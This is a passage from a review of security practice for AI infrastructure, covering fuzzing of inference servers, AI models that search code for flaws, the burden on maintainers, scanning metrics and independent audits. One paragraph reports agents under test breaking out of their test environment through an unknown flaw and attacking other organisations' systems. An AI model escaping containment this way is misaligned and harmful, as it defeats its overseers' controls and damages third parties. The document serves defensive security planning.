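Zhao and colleagues report 15 potential vulnerabilities, but this breakdown adds up to 13. The developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers.

The corrupted answers are the most worrying because nobody may notice them. In one test, the researchers asked a model an arithmetic question whose answer was 87. The model answered correctly in all ten trials when the request ran alone. When an attacking request ran alongside it, the model left out one of the numbers it was supposed to add and answered 63 every time. The server reported no error. However, the attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer would be, because changing the text of the attacking request didn't change the answer.

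In another test, a single client almost stopped a vLLM server by repeatedly sending the same valid request. Before the attack, eight other clients had completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12 milliseconds for the first word. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests got a first word, after a median wait of 19 seconds. Limiting each user to one request at a time would not have helped, because the attacker never had more than one running.

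GRIEF found an SGLang crash in about two minutes, which suggests that this kind of testing is still fairly new for these servers. A team that runs its own inference servers should fuzz a test copy with the same adapters and cache settings as the real ones, though eight hours of fuzzing without a failure doesn't prove that the server is safe.

Fuzzing can also find flaws in the applications built around models. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes AgentFuzz, which found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 popular open-source AI agent applications.

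### AI models that read code

General AI models can search code for flaws without starting from a known one. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its Claude models' search of open-source software. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 of them.

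Some of the published flaws are in software that AI developers depend on, such as runc, which starts containers, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The published list has no flaws in inference servers, but Anthropic may have found some in them, because the list leaves out flaws still in their disclosure period.

The best comparison for AI infrastructure is still the one by Dong and colleagues, in which 61% of Claude Code's reports were wrong. Newer models probably do better. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an October test on a different codebase, in which 94.5% of the reports produced with DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

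These accuracy rates can overstate how useful the reports are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its "true positives" include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, both of which still take up maintainers' time.

The models also tend to overrate severity. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's later ratings with the software maintainers' ratings. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that severe. A team that ranks its work by the model's ratings would treat almost every finding as urgent.

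Garrity also doubts that so many findings are real, because Anthropic's public ledger then showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit replaces it with a new one. Garrity's more direct example is curl, a widely used download tool, whose maintainer received five findings from Anthropic's model and confirmed one vulnerability. But five findings are too few to give a useful error rate.

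### The burden on maintainers

In open-source projects, the people who have to read all these reports are often volunteers. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes an effort by the Open Source Security Foundation to collect advice and policy templates for dealing with them. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 proved valid. In 2026, curl's maintainer instead described a large number of good reports, which are more useful but still take time to handle.

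Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automatic fuzzing services that predate AI-driven discovery, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws.

| Programme | How reports reach the maintainers | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Selected by the finder | 87 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
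| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, without outside review | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Syzbot's figures suggest that the problem is older than AI. The programmes cover different software and periods, so how they send reports may explain only part of the gap. Anthropic's unreviewed submissions may also include more false reports.

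Filtering out false reports before sending the rest is considerate and probably gets more flaws fixed. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Yin and Leow, 2026) describes a four-stage system in which each stage removes false reports left by the one before. The system has found 203 confirmed flaws in open-source software. An AI developer that finds a flaw in a package it uses should confirm the flaw before reporting it and include a fix if possible.

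The developer's own code is a better place to start, because the people who find a flaw there can also fix it. Lbath and colleagues report that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code with AI, although nobody knows how many flaws remain.

### Whether attackers gain more

Attackers can use the same models. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later. In a test by Anthropic, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built a working exploit in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Restricting the strongest models therefore gives defenders months to prepare, but probably not years.

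Fixes can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview has written browser exploits from public fixes within hours. So when a team gets a flaw in vLLM fixed, it has to install the fix quickly on its own servers.

So far, public records don't show attacks getting faster. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication, the median time to listing was between two and five days each year from 2022 to 2026. Repairs haven't become faster either. In a sample of flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, vendors' median repair time has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Lbath and colleagues point out that defenders may be keeping pace with many more findings, or attackers may not yet be using these models on a large scale, but the records can't show which explanation is right.

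At least one serious case has already occurred at an AI company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, then attacked other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Strict limits on outgoing connections might have contained the agents, depending on where the flaw was.

Defenders have the clearest advantage with private code, which they can search before release and most attackers can't read. With open-source software, both sides can find the same flaw, and slow repairs favour the attacker. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. An organisation that finds a flaw in a shared package should therefore protect its own servers without waiting for the official fix.

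### Measuring the whole programme

The number of findings is a poor measure of a scanning programme, because it falls both when the systems get safer and when the scanner breaks. These measures are harder to misread, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems scanned successfully on time ÷ all systems | The inventory may be incomplete |
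| Detection delay | Time from when a scan could first have found a flaw to the first alert | Leaves out flaws that nobody has found |
| Repeat findings | Flaws that return within 90 days ÷ flaws closed | A rebuilt server can make an old flaw look new |
| Planted flaws | Test flaws found ÷ test flaws planted | Covers only mistakes that someone thought of |
| Red-team follow-up | Red-team findings with an automatic check ÷ those that a scanner could check | A check may catch only the original attack |

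The median detection time can hide long delays. If the scanner finds nine flaws within a day and the tenth after two months, the median is still a day or less. The team should also report the slowest cases.

Repeat findings often come from an unrepaired image or template. If 30 of 200 closed flaws come back, the repeat rate is 15%, and repairing a few templates may remove most of the repeats.

A team can test the whole process from scanning to repair by deliberately planting flaws, such as an outdated package in an unused image, a fake key in a repository, or an open storage bucket that contains only a dummy file. Unlike decoy servers, which attract outside attackers, planted flaws test whether the organisation notices its own mistakes. The people who handle alerts shouldn't know where the flaws are, but one manager should keep a list and remove them afterwards. The team should find out why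 each missed flaw was missed, because the scanner may have failed or someone may have dismissed its warning.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if a programme finds all 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

Grzelak and colleagues don't say how many of Google's red-team findings become automatic checks. A new check should raise an alert on a saved copy of the vulnerable system but not on the repaired one. Some findings can't become scans. For example, if the red team got in by persuading an employee to share a password, the organisation needs a better way to verify callers.

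### Estimating how many servers are missing

Coverage is hard to calculate when nobody knows the total number of systems. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate it from two incomplete lists:

**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists**

Suppose the inventory lists 400 servers and an outside scan finds 120, of which 96 are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains 80% of the servers the scan found. If it also contains 80% of all servers, the total is 400 × 120 ÷ 96 = 500. The two lists together contain 400 + 120 − 96 = 424 different servers, so about 76 are on neither.

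Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 40 servers either way, so about 35 to 115 servers could plausibly be missing.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a server in the inventory is as likely as any other to turn up in the scan. Often it is more likely, because official servers tend to have public names, which makes them easier for an outside scan to find, while a forgotten test server may sit behind a firewall. Suppose the scan finds 24% of the listed servers but only 8% of the unlisted ones. If there are 300 unlisted servers, it finds 96 listed and 24 unlisted, the same result as before, but the true total is 700 and 276 servers are on neither list.

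The formula can also overestimate the total. If the security team puts every server it registers behind a firewall, the unlisted ones will be easier to find from outside. Suppose there are only 50 unlisted servers and the scan finds 24 of them. The formula still gives 500, but the true total is 450.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If six servers appear under different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap drops to 90 and the estimate rises to 533. The team should match servers by something more stable than a name, such as the cloud provider's machine number, and make both lists on the same day.

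A third list, such as one drawn from cloud bills, can help reveal dependence between the first two. If estimates from different pairs of lists disagree widely, the team shouldn't rely on any one of them. Even a rough estimate is useful if it prompts someone to look for the missing servers.

### What outsiders can check

AI developers publish little about how well they scan their own systems. Google describes the practice without giving results, and Anthropic's detailed totals cover other people's software, not its own clusters and inference servers. Companies have good reasons not to list their unfixed flaws, but they could safely publish their scan coverage and repair times for the previous year, which would be far more informative than a statement that they scan continuously.

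Even published figures can be hard to check. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding details and expecting people to trust its figures. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and usually releases the full text later. Anyone can then check the text against the hash, but a match doesn't show that the flaw is real. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because it had counted many findings twice.

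The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks companies that make the most capable models to define which attackers they need to keep out and to protect their models and infrastructure against those attackers. Its suggested measures include outside security reviews, red-team exercises and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. Companies that sign commit to good security and have to report to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't require them to publish scan results, so a signature is weak evidence that their scans work.

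An outsider can see whether a company publishes security advisories, pays for reports of flaws and holds a certification such as FedRAMP's. With permission, an outsider can also test the company's public servers. None of this shows whether the company's inventory is complete, how long repairs take or what is wrong inside a training cluster.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent auditors need access to such confidential information. They propose four levels of assurance, with auditors at the lower levels relying more on what the company tells them. They recommend the first level for advanced AI developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which makes sense for scan results too.

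An auditor with inside access can test a scanning programme with fairly little effort. They can pick machines at random from the cloud bills instead of the security team's inventory, and ask for each one's last successful scan. They can also choose some closed findings and rescan the affected systems, or plant a few harmless flaws and see how long the company takes to notice.
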